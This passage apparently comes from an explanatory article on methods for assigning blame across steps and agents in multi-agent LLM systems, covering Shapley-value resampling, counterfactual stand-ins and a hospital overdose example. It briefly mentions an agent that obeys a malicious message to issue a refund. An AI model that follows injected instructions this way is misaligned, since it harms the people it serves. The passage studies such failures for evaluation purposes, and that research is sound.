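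Shah's method returns to a chosen step, has the same agent decide again many times, and continues each run to the end. It calculates Shapley values by keeping some steps fixed and having the agent repeat the others. In a simulated test, the outcome was bad only if both of two steps went wrong. The total to attribute was 0.91, which implies that each step had a 0.3 chance of going wrong when repeated. The two-car formula then gives each step ½ × 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.455 (a new calculation), close to Shah's estimates of 0.44 and 0.45.

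This self-baseline compares the agent with its own behavior, so an agent that always obeys the malicious message gets no blame. Shah's software can also force a different action. Forcing the agent to refuse the refund would instead compare its behavior with what its rules require.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes two similar methods. C3 keeps the earlier conversation fixed and samples other messages one agent could have sent. CausalFlow replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the failure becomes a success. This is closer to the best-alternative reference.

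### When failure and harm come apart

Most of these studies measure whether a team completed its task, so they are only indirect evidence about blame for harm. An empty answer and a dangerous one may both count as failures, but their consequences can be very different.

Suppose a hospital's Database agent returns a drug dose ten times too high, another agent passes it on, and the patient gets an overdose. We can compare the Database agent with two stand-ins, leaving the other agents unchanged. The first returns an empty table, so the team reports no dose. The second is a weaker model that returns the right dose with probability 0.6 and the same wrong dose otherwise. The table shows the Database agent's blame (new calculations).

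| Stand-in | Blame for the failed task | Blame for the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Empty table | 0 | 1 |
| Weaker model | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the empty table as the reference, the Database agent gets no blame for the failed task, because the team would have failed anyway. But it gets all the blame for the overdose, because giving no dose would have been safer than giving the wrong one. With the weaker model as the reference, the two measures agree, because that model fails exactly when it causes an overdose.

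The framework Lu and colleagues use accepts any score of a run, so someone could repeat their experiments with harm in place of task success. The medical audit comes closest so far, but it scores answers to test questions, not patient outcomes. Scoring harm could reverse the verdict on a reviewer that blocks dangerous answers. If removing the reviewer lets the team finish more tasks but also hurts more people, the reviewer gets blame when runs are scored by task success and credit when they are scored by harm.
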